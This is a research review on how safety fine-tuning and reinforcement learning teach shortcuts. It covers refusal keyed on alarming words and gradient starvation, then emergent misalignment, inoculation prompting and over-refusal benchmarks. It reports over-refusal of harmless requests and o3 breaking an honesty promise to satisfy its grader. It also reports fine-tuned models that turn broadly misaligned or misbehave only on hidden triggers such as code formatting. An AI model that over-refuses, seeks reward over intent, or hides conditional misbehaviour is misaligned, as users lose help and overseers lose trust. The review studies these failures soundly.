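| Rewards | Group average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

As the model improves, fewer groups contain both successes and failures. If the model refuses 90% of the time, 34% of groups of four contain both refusals and answers, and at 99% only 4% do. The signal from each mixed group doesn't fade, because a single failure in a group of four has a large negative advantage.

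Under cross-entropy, a conflict example that the model gets confidently wrong has the most influence on the update, but under GRPO it may have none. If the model refuses the harmless request about the stuck process 98% of the time, all four replies are refusals in 92% of groups. Every reply in those groups earns the same reward, 0, so the groups don't push the model towards answering.

### Three phases of safety training

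In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim to have observed gradient starvation during safety training. They trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, using rewards from a GPT-4o judge.

The researchers looked for two shortcuts, sensitive words and formatting. Formatting here means the markers that chat software puts around a user's request. These markers accompany every refusal in the training data, so a model can tie refusal to them. The researchers measured this dependence by how much the share of harmful requests the model blocks falls when the usual formatting is missing.

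| Training steps | What they observed | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Reward rose quickly, over-refusal rose, and the formatting gap widened | The model relies on formatting |
| 40–100 | Reward stayed near its maximum, the gap narrowed, and over-refusal kept rising | The model relies on sensitive words |
| After 100 | Reward levelled off near 1, and the policy-gradient loss fell sharply | Gradient starvation |

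The evidence for the first phase is fairly direct, because the researchers varied the formatting while keeping the request the same. The second phase is harder to interpret. Over-refusal was already rising in the first phase, so its continued rise doesn't show that the model switched to a new cue. The standard run also seems to have used only harmful prompts, since the harmless ones come from a later step of the proposed method. In that case, refusing everything would earn full reward, and over-refusal could rise even if the model ignored the words in the prompts.

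A separate test on the finished 7-billion-parameter model gives better evidence about wording. The researchers had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each of 150 harmful prompts, keeping the sensitive words. The model trained with ordinary GRPO blocked 98.7% of the harmful prompts and refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems had fallen by only one percentage point, to 91.8%, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

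The model therefore barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones that used the same words. However, the paired prompts may also have shared a topic or style, so the words weren't necessarily the cue. Testing the model on harmless requests about the same topics, but without the sensitive words, would help separate these explanations.

### Is the fading signal gradient starvation?

The third phase is weak evidence for starvation. When every reply earns full reward, all the advantages are zero regardless of which feature produced the replies, so a model that judged harm perfectly would show the same fading signal.

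The policy-gradient loss is also only an indirect measure of the gradient. Because a group's advantages add up to zero, its contribution to this loss under the formula in *DeShortcut-Align* is zero at the start of an update, even when the gradient is large.

Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a simplified linear model, which they call a heuristic analysis. The model's score adds a harm feature, which varies a lot between requests, to a shortcut feature, which hardly varies. The gradient for the shortcut is less noisy, so training adjusts its weight first. In mathematics, the correct answers differ from one problem to the next, so the shortcut can't produce them and the error remains. In safety training, nearly every correct reply is a similar refusal, so the shortcut can remove almost all the error, and the model then stops learning about harm.

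This model describes formatting better than wording. A feature that hardly varies is close to a constant, so relying on it amounts to refusing every request. Alarming words appear in only some requests, so a language model can use them to tell requests apart.

Evidence for starvation would have to show that the signal for harm faded sooner because the model had learned the words.

### Removing the two shortcuts

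The DeShortcut-Align method has three stages:

- **Finding sensitive words.** The program hides one token of a harmful request at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's refusal changes. It keeps at most the 15 most influential tokens, and never more than half of the request.
- **Adding conflict examples.** GPT-4o writes a harmless request that contains those tokens, and the judge rewards a helpful answer to it. For reinforcement learning, the 7B model had 400 harmful prompts and 220 harmless ones, and the 14B model had 340 and 170.
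- **Removing the dependence on formatting.** During training, the program blocks the model's attention to the formatting markers and trains it to give the same reply that it gave with them visible. In reinforcement learning, this applies only to replies that the judge scored above 0.8.

The researchers tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In these results, over-refusal includes any failure to answer a harmless request fully and without unwarranted warnings.

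| Model and training | Harmful requests blocked | Drop without usual formatting | Over-refusal | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before safety training | 46.4% | 1.2 points | 1.7% | 67.7 |
| 7B, SFT | 90.2% | 12.8 points | 48.7% | 62.1 |
| 7B, SFT with the method | 86.1% | 3.6 points | 33.7% | 62.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | 99.9% | 6.5 points | 74.3% | 63.9 |
| 7B, GRPO with the method | 97.1% | 3.6 points | 31.0% | 65.8 |
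| 14B, before safety training | 60.9% | −1.3 points | 3.0% | 74.8 |
| 14B, SFT | 95.4% | 7.6 points | 45.0% | 67.5 |
| 14B, SFT with the method | 88.6% | 4.0 points | 22.7% | 70.3 |
| 14B, GRPO | 99.5% | 11.7 points | 42.3% | 73.9 |
| 14B, GRPO with the method | 95.0% | 3.7 points | 20.3% | 76.6 |

The method more than halved over-refusal under GRPO in both models, but the models also blocked slightly fewer harmful requests. On the 150 pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 94.7% to 32.7%, while the model still blocked 98.0% of the harmful ones. This test favours the method somewhat, because the same procedure generated both the test prompts and the harmless training prompts.

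The conflict examples and the formatting step fixed different problems. With only the conflict examples, the 7B model's over-refusal under GRPO fell to 28.7%, but its drop without the usual formatting doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 points. With only the formatting step, that drop shrank to 2.6 points, but over-refusal stayed at 70%. Discouraging reliance on one cue can therefore increase reliance on another, as the length penalty may have done in reward modelling. The runs with different random seeds covered only SFT on a smaller model, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

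The choice of words mattered less than the presence of harmless requests. In an SFT experiment on the 7B model, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3% when the program picked the words at random and to 28.0% when it picked the most influential ones. Random words therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement, though the model trained with them blocked fewer harmful requests (80.2%, compared with 85.9%).

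With the full method, the average reward stayed between about 0.85 and 0.95 and the policy-gradient loss remained larger. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept learning instead of settling on a shortcut. But prompts that the model sometimes fails would sustain the learning signal whether or not a shortcut had starved the harm feature earlier.

### Groups that teach nothing

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, use "gradient starvation" for a different problem. In their sense, a group of replies is starved when every reply passes or every reply fails, as in the last two rows of the four-reply table, whether or not features compete.

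If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G replies gives no signal with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model succeeds 25% of the time, a group of four replies has a 32% chance of all succeeding or all failing, in which case it gives no signal. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems, 69% of the 800 groups they logged gave no signal. The proportion was higher because success rates varied widely, and the model solved many problems either always or never.

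All four replies were wrong in 55% of the logged groups, and all four were right in only 14.5%, so when the signal disappeared, it was usually because every reply had failed. This is almost the opposite of starvation between features, where the signal disappears because the model already gets the answers right.

Their remedy is to give every correct reply an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other replies in the group. If all four replies fail, training makes all of them less likely, which leaves more probability for other replies, including correct ones. They prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one reply in a group succeeds.

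| Replies per group | Group average | Fixed +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The table gives accuracy on test problems, which was 25.5% before training. The recovery with eight replies supports the diagnosis, because larger groups are less likely to be all right or all wrong. But using eight replies also gave the model more to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer of those uniform groups.

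Lost signal may not explain the whole difference with four replies either. For any one problem, both rules push the model in the same direction on average. At a 25% success rate, the average push is only about 1.4 times as strong with the fixed rule, by the paper's calculation. Nie and colleagues argue that getting some signal from every group is what matters, and an intermediate rule that gets a weak signal from groups that would otherwise give none did score between the two. But they don't establish why getting a signal from every group should matter so much more than the average push.

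The remedy wouldn't strengthen a neglected harm feature. If a model refuses a harmful request four times because of one alarming word, the fixed rule rewards all four refusals, and that reward doesn't favour relying on the request's harmfulness over relying on the word.

### Easy problems come first

Reinforcement learning also tends to improve what a model can already do. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them, then trained a separate copy on each difficulty level. The copies trained on easy problems improved substantially on those problems, while those trained on hard ones improved little.

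The separate copies suggest that easy problems did not crowd out hard ones, although the pattern resembles starvation. If easy problems had removed the training signal for hard ones, training on hard problems alone should have restored it. Performance on hard problems still improved slowly, probably because the model rarely produced a correct reply to reinforce.

The small gains on hard problems were nevertheless useful. The researchers gave each model 128 attempts at every test problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded:

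| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

When training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems it could not solve before training. It also began to fail on easier problems it had previously solved, which lowered its overall score.

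Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress to reliance on features from pretraining. They compared several released models with linear approximations around their starting weights, which the theory in *Gradient Starvation* also uses. The approximation was accurate for four models trained by reinforcement learning (a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13) and very inaccurate for two trained by SFT (12.7 and 17.9). Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less than SFT did. These models had learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show that the training method alone made the difference.

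If safety training behaves similarly, reinforcement learning could teach a model to use a harm feature it already represents, but would be poorly suited to creating one. The model would also have to use that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate rule that the change in a reply's probability is proportional to that probability multiplied by a measure of how strongly training favours the reply. A rare strategy therefore becomes more common only slowly, even when training favours it, and it has no advantage over a shortcut that earns the same reward.

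### The grader as a shortcut

A model trained on many different tasks could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. What the grader rewards is a proxy for what the developer or user wants, just as alarming wording is a proxy for harm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls pursuit of this proxy reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

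Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the copy trained on the first set then favours finishing the task more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents give the two authorities opposite preferences because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

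They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether each model had learned to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise.

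| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: documents say the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference matters more than the individual rates. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

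A second experiment used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference during training over the preferences of users or leadership, or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the invented documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later versions of o3 hadn't simply become more responsive to such documents.

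This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run, at least on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

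Conflict examples are less useful when the shortcut is predicting what the grader will reward. A harmless request about killing a process distinguishes a model that judges harm from one that reacts to alarming words. But if the grader correctly rewards an answer, a model that predicts the grader well will also answer and earn full reward, so the reward doesn't push the model away from predicting the grader. If the grader mistakenly rewards a refusal, the model that predicts this earns more than one that judges harm correctly.

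### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if no one rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a population. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level depends on its covariance with success. If replies that reason about the grader pass more often, training makes those replies more common even if the grader never sees the reasoning.

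When every reply earns the same reward, the covariance between any trait and reward is zero. Selection then stops for every trait, useful or harmful, so a shortcut that spread earlier can remain.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

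Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Varied training may add to this advantage. If 1,000 training updates all come from one environment, they can all reinforce a trick that works only there. If they come equally from 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce that trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

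Variety in training should therefore weaken a habit such as refusing any request that contains "kill", while leaving reward-seeking intact or relatively stronger. But doing what the developer intends is also a general strategy, and it earns the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking could outcompete narrow tricks because it is more general, but that is no reason to expect it to outcompete the intended behaviour.

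General strategies other than reward-seeking would also score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Which one a model learns may depend on what it already represents, how easily it can predict the grader, and how often the grader rewards something the developer didn't want.

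## When does fine-tuning teach a broad disposition instead of a narrow cue?

Fine-tuning tends to teach a broad disposition when the model already represents one that would explain the training replies, and when nothing in the data ties those replies to a particular context. Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on subjects that never appear in the training data, so fine-tuning is not limited to teaching surface cues, such as an alarming word in the refusal experiments.

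### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

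In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of answers to open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks.

The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same coding requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second is especially informative because it used the same replies that had produced misalignment in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code leads to misalignment only when the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions.

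Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment even with harmless data. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

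Some of the misalignment may come from forgetting earlier safety training instead of learning a bad disposition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Forgetting can't easily explain the insecure-code result, because training on secure code should have caused a similar amount of forgetting.

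### Broad behaviour behind a narrow cue

The jump from 20% to 65% shows that the insecure-code model had also learned to respond to context. The training data contained only coding tasks, so it was consistent with both a model that misbehaves everywhere and one that misbehaves only when a prompt looks like code. Adding ordinary conversations with good answers to the data rules out the model that misbehaves everywhere.

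Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations in different proportions. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for that model and to 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

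In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model answered normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These models learned a narrow cue for when to misbehave, but the misbehaviour itself was broad. The fish model's misbehaviour extended beyond poisoned recipes, and the code model gave bad answers on many subjects when the format resembled its training data. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have missed both problems.

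### Why the general solution can be easier

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about finance, or by becoming a generally harmful assistant. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution is easier to learn, even though it changes more behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default. Zhang and colleagues report that the broad solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

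Broadly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if it still works after small disturbances. The arithmetic from the refusal example shows how a general solution could be more efficient. Suppose the model represents a general harmful persona three times as strongly as the narrow rule "give bad advice about finance". To reach a margin of 5, the persona alone needs a weight of 1.67, while the narrow rule alone needs 5. Training would therefore favour the persona, as it favoured wording over harm in the refusal example.

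Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They searched for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved clearly better on other subjects. The apparent advantages shrank as they tested on more questions, and they found no such pair. This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to learn in general, because it covers one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate adds no examples that would favour the narrow solution.

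The strongest evidence that the persona predates fine-tuning comes from an intervention in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activity and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed the same number of random directions. Adding the identified directions to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned also made it broadly misaligned.

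The directions overlapped with a direction linked to the model's normal assistant behaviour, so removing them might have damaged that behaviour in general. But the result was the same when the researchers excluded the overlap. The model seems to have become misaligned through something it already represented.

A model's activations before fine-tuning also help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used these activations on test questions to predict how harmless the fine-tuned models' answers would be, and explained 20–50% of the variation between questions.

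An easy feature therefore needn't be superficial. Pretraining affects which features are easy to extract, and in text about people, certain traits often appear together. For a model that has learned these associations, a whole character may be easier to adopt than an isolated habit. The same bias could help developers if their examples of good behaviour evoked a broadly good character, but these experiments don't test that.

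### Giving the model another explanation

In the educational control, the user's request explained why the assistant wrote insecure code. Inoculation prompting deliberately provides such an explanation. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that calls for the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the Spanish instruction, the trained model reliably answered in French.

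The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant while training it on insecure code. When tested without that instruction, the trained model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned writing code, but not errors or malice, didn't help.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. When they told the model in the training prompt that reviews mentioning ambience had higher scores, it relied less on the shortcut, and the best version of the prompt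 recovered most of the lost accuracy. Making the same claim about food or shoe size helped much less.

Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt usually protected better if it drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings.

### Does the instruction starve the trait?

Inoculation could work by weakening the training signal, much as a dominant feature does in gradient starvation. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 1% without an instruction to speak Spanish and 95% with it. The instruction reduces the magnitude of the gradient on that word's logit from 0.99 to 0.05, so training would do little to make the model speak Spanish by default.

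Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

change in the trait without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level with the instruction before training).

Here, k measures how well what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. In a test covering eight traits, k was usually close to 1. Suppose a trait has a level of 10 before training and 90 in the training data, and k is 1:

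| Instruction during training | Level with it, before training | Change left to learn | Level afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Mild | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Strong | 85 | 5 | 15 |

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for preference training in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. If a prompt already makes the model express one of these concepts, training only has to teach the rest. They assume that the concepts are statistically independent, which often isn't true. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

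We would expect this side effect from starvation, because a smaller error weakens the signal for every feature that could have reduced it. The restaurant experiment avoided the problem because mentioning ambience only narrowed the score to 3 or 4, so the model still had to read the review to choose between them. If ambience had determined the exact score, the instruction might have removed the signal for learning sentiment too.

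Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the explanation more directly by measuring the training signal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" replies and calculated how closely the push from training aligned with a direction for that trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the average was 0.0145 with neutral instructions and 0.0023 with instructions to be evil. The instructions to be evil also lowered the loss on the evil replies.

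A missing signal should stop a model from acquiring a trait but not remove one it already has, and the results for models that were already evil fit this too. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly evil model on evil data, using three inoculation prompts in rotation, its score was only 0.7 points lower than without them on a 100-point scale. When they started from the original model, the final score was about 32 with the same prompts and 92 without them.

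However, Grant and colleagues conclude that the change along this direction is only part of the explanation. Reversing the gradient along this direction affected how much of the trait the model learned, but removing it left the protection from inoculation intact. Removing it is a weak test of starvation, because inoculation had already brought it close to zero. A better test would be to remove it from ordinary training and see whether the model still became evil.

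In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the persona directions from the model's activations prevented misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradients had no effect. This suggests that a model can learn a broad trait even when training doesn't push it along the most obvious directions, so a weak training signal along one direction doesn't show that the whole signal is gone.

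### The trait can remain behind the prompt

The model may also learn the trait but express it only when something resembles the inoculation prompt. A different context alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause this. Grant and colleagues found that random sentences left 97% of the trait in place and neutral instructions left 95%. But a single fixed inoculation prompt protected much better than a rotating set of three, perhaps because it is easier for a model to tie a trait to one prompt.

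Dubiński and colleagues found many cases of this. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions were framed as educational. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but some did when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

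Shared wording may only partly explain why some prompts bring a trait back after inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by their wording, their meaning, and the internal activity they produced in the fine-tuned model. Similar internal activity best predicted which prompts would bring the trait back. The result is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

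Gradient starvation can explain why the model shows less of the trait in its ordinary behaviour, but the trait returns in particular contexts, which shows that the model has learned something about it. Starvation and this learning probably both contribute.

### Does training on reasons help?

If how a trait spreads depends on what explains the training replies, giving the model good explanations might help it learn the intended trait. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024) was an early version of this approach. Models learned the text of a safety policy and practised reasoning about how it applied to a request before answering.

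Dubiński and colleagues later tested whether reasoning reduces the misalignment that inoculation leaves behind. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented this as a game. When they repeated that instruction in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to 18.4% of unrelated questions. Most of the improvement came from training on answers from a model that reasoned first, which reduced the rate to 6.3% even with the reasoning deleted. Including the reasoning reduced it to 3.1%.

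For refusals, replies that gave only a reason already led to less over-refusal than replies with a stock sentence. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, went further by comparing three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B:

- **Plain SFT** used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.
- **Reasoning-augmented SFT** added reasoning, written by GPT-4o, before the decision to answer or refuse.
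- **ORPO**, a form of preference training, used pairs of better and worse replies to 11,179 prompts drawn from BeaverTails.

They also tested the models on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which contains disguised requests, and StrongREJECT, which contains direct requests and several kinds of jailbreak. They again used XSTest to measure over-refusal.

| Model and training | Harmful replies (WildJailbreak) | Harmful replies (StrongREJECT) | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
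|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

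Training on reasoning reduced both harmful replies on StrongREJECT and over-refusal in all three models, compared with plain SFT. A model that had only become more or less willing to refuse would have improved on just one of these. But training on reasoning helped much less with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where it did not help Qwen at all.

Preference training gave the fewest harmful replies, but it used different data from the other two methods, so the method may not explain all of the difference. The researchers also counted over-refusals by searching for set phrases, which can miss a refusal that only gives reasons, so Gemma's over-refusal rate of 0.8% may be an underestimate.

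### How the models compute a refusal

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how each method changed the models internally. They measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference in its activity between harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after plain SFT and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training on reasoning.

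The researchers then replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from a different prompt to see which parts affected refusal. In Llama, one attention head, a component that moves information between words, had the largest effect after plain SFT. After training on reasoning, one of the blocks that process each position separately had the largest effect. The other models didn't show the same pattern. In Qwen, these blocks had the largest effect whichever method the researchers used.

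Training on reasoning changes how a model arrives at a refusal, but this doesn't mean the model has a better concept of harm. Some of the internal change may come from the format of the replies, because a model that reasons first can decide later in its reply whether to refuse.

The model may score better because it learned to judge harm and base its decision on that judgement, or because it learned to imitate the kind of explanation GPT-4o writes, along with the decision that usually follows. Either could work on unfamiliar requests that resemble the training data closely enough. Even a model that judges harm accurately might refuse because training rewarded refusals, without any broader aversion to causing harm. We can't tell which of these is true from refusal rates or from a difference in the refusal direction.

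## Which tests show what a model has learned, and why?

Tests of a finished model can show how much it relies on wording and how much on harm. To find out why, researchers have to change the training and compare the resulting models.

### Measuring two effects at once

Suppose a model refuses the four kinds of request from the first section at these rates, which are invented:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Effect of harm |
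|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds dangerous | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
| Sounds innocent | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Effect of wording | 58 points | 58 points | |

The average effect is 58 percentage points for wording and 38 for harm, so the model responds to both, but more to wording.

A test with only the business partner and rye bread requests would give rates of 98% and 2%, which look like nearly perfect judgement. The 96-point difference is the sum of the two effects, and we can't work out how much each contributes from these two rates alone.

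Many tests leave out only the harmful requests that sound innocent. The remaining three cells give the right averages here because the effects of harm and of sounding dangerous are additive. But the three-cell test would give the same result if the model refused innocent-sounding harmful requests 2% of the time instead of 40%, even though harm would then have an effect only when the request also sounded dangerous.

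The comparison also depends on the scale. If we treat the rates as probabilities for a typical request, the refusal score a × wording + b × harm fits them with a = 2.15 and b = 1.74. Wording then has about 1.2 times the weight of harm, compared with 1.5 times in percentages. Percentages understate changes near 0% and 100%.

### Changing one word

A minimal pair is two requests that differ in only one respect. In "kill a stuck process", replacing "kill" with "terminate" removes the alarming word but leaves the request harmless, while replacing "process" with "person" keeps the alarming word and makes the request harmful. Paraphrase tests reword more of the request but preserve its meaning.

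In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took benign prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless-sounding synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. As a control, they replaced a word that seemed unimportant, which changed refusals by at most 2 points. The control is needed because a model that has refused a prompt once may answer it on another attempt even if the wording stays the same.

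Swapping in synonyms also made the models answer more of the harmful prompts, so some of their correct refusals had depended on wording. A test that uses only harmless requests can't detect this.

Adding a word to a prompt is a less clean test than replacing one. When Zhang and colleagues added ten strongly alarming words, one at a time, to the end of harmless prompts, one model's refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A sexual term at the end of a recipe request could change what the user seems to want, so the model may not be reacting to the wording alone.

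Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, automate the search for the phrase that triggers a refusal. Their program deletes parts of a refused prompt until it finds a minimal fragment that the model still refuses. In their example about killing a Python process, the fragment is "kill", and the model answers when the program substitutes "terminate". The substitution is stronger evidence than the refused fragment, because the fragment lacks the context that made the full request harmless and a model could reasonably refuse it.

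The difficulty of a minimal pair depends on how its harmless version is written. According to *The Safety Operator* (2026), models almost never refuse harmless versions that state a protective purpose, such as explaining security measures to prevent a crime, but they refuse about 18–20% of ambiguous versions that share sensitive words with the harmful prompt. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) varies the context more systematically, for example by placing "shoot" in competitive games and "morphine" in academic chemistry.

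### Limits of over-refusal benchmarks

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become too easy for the strongest models. Larger benchmarks rely on language models to write the prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still seem harmful, then filtering them with several models. Zhou and colleagues found many prompts in it that were unsafe but labelled safe, so the benchmark counts correct refusals of those prompts as errors.

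*ORFuzz* (2025) searches automatically for prompts that provoke refusals. Its 1,855 test cases produced an average over-refusal rate of 63.56% across ten models. Zhou and colleagues object that nearly all its prompts place a malicious sentence inside a harmless instruction, and that 48% ask the model to repeat that sentence. Whether a model should repeat it depends on the developer's policy. A higher over-refusal rate on a new benchmark can therefore come from harder prompts or from more questionable labels.

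### Mistakes in counting refusals

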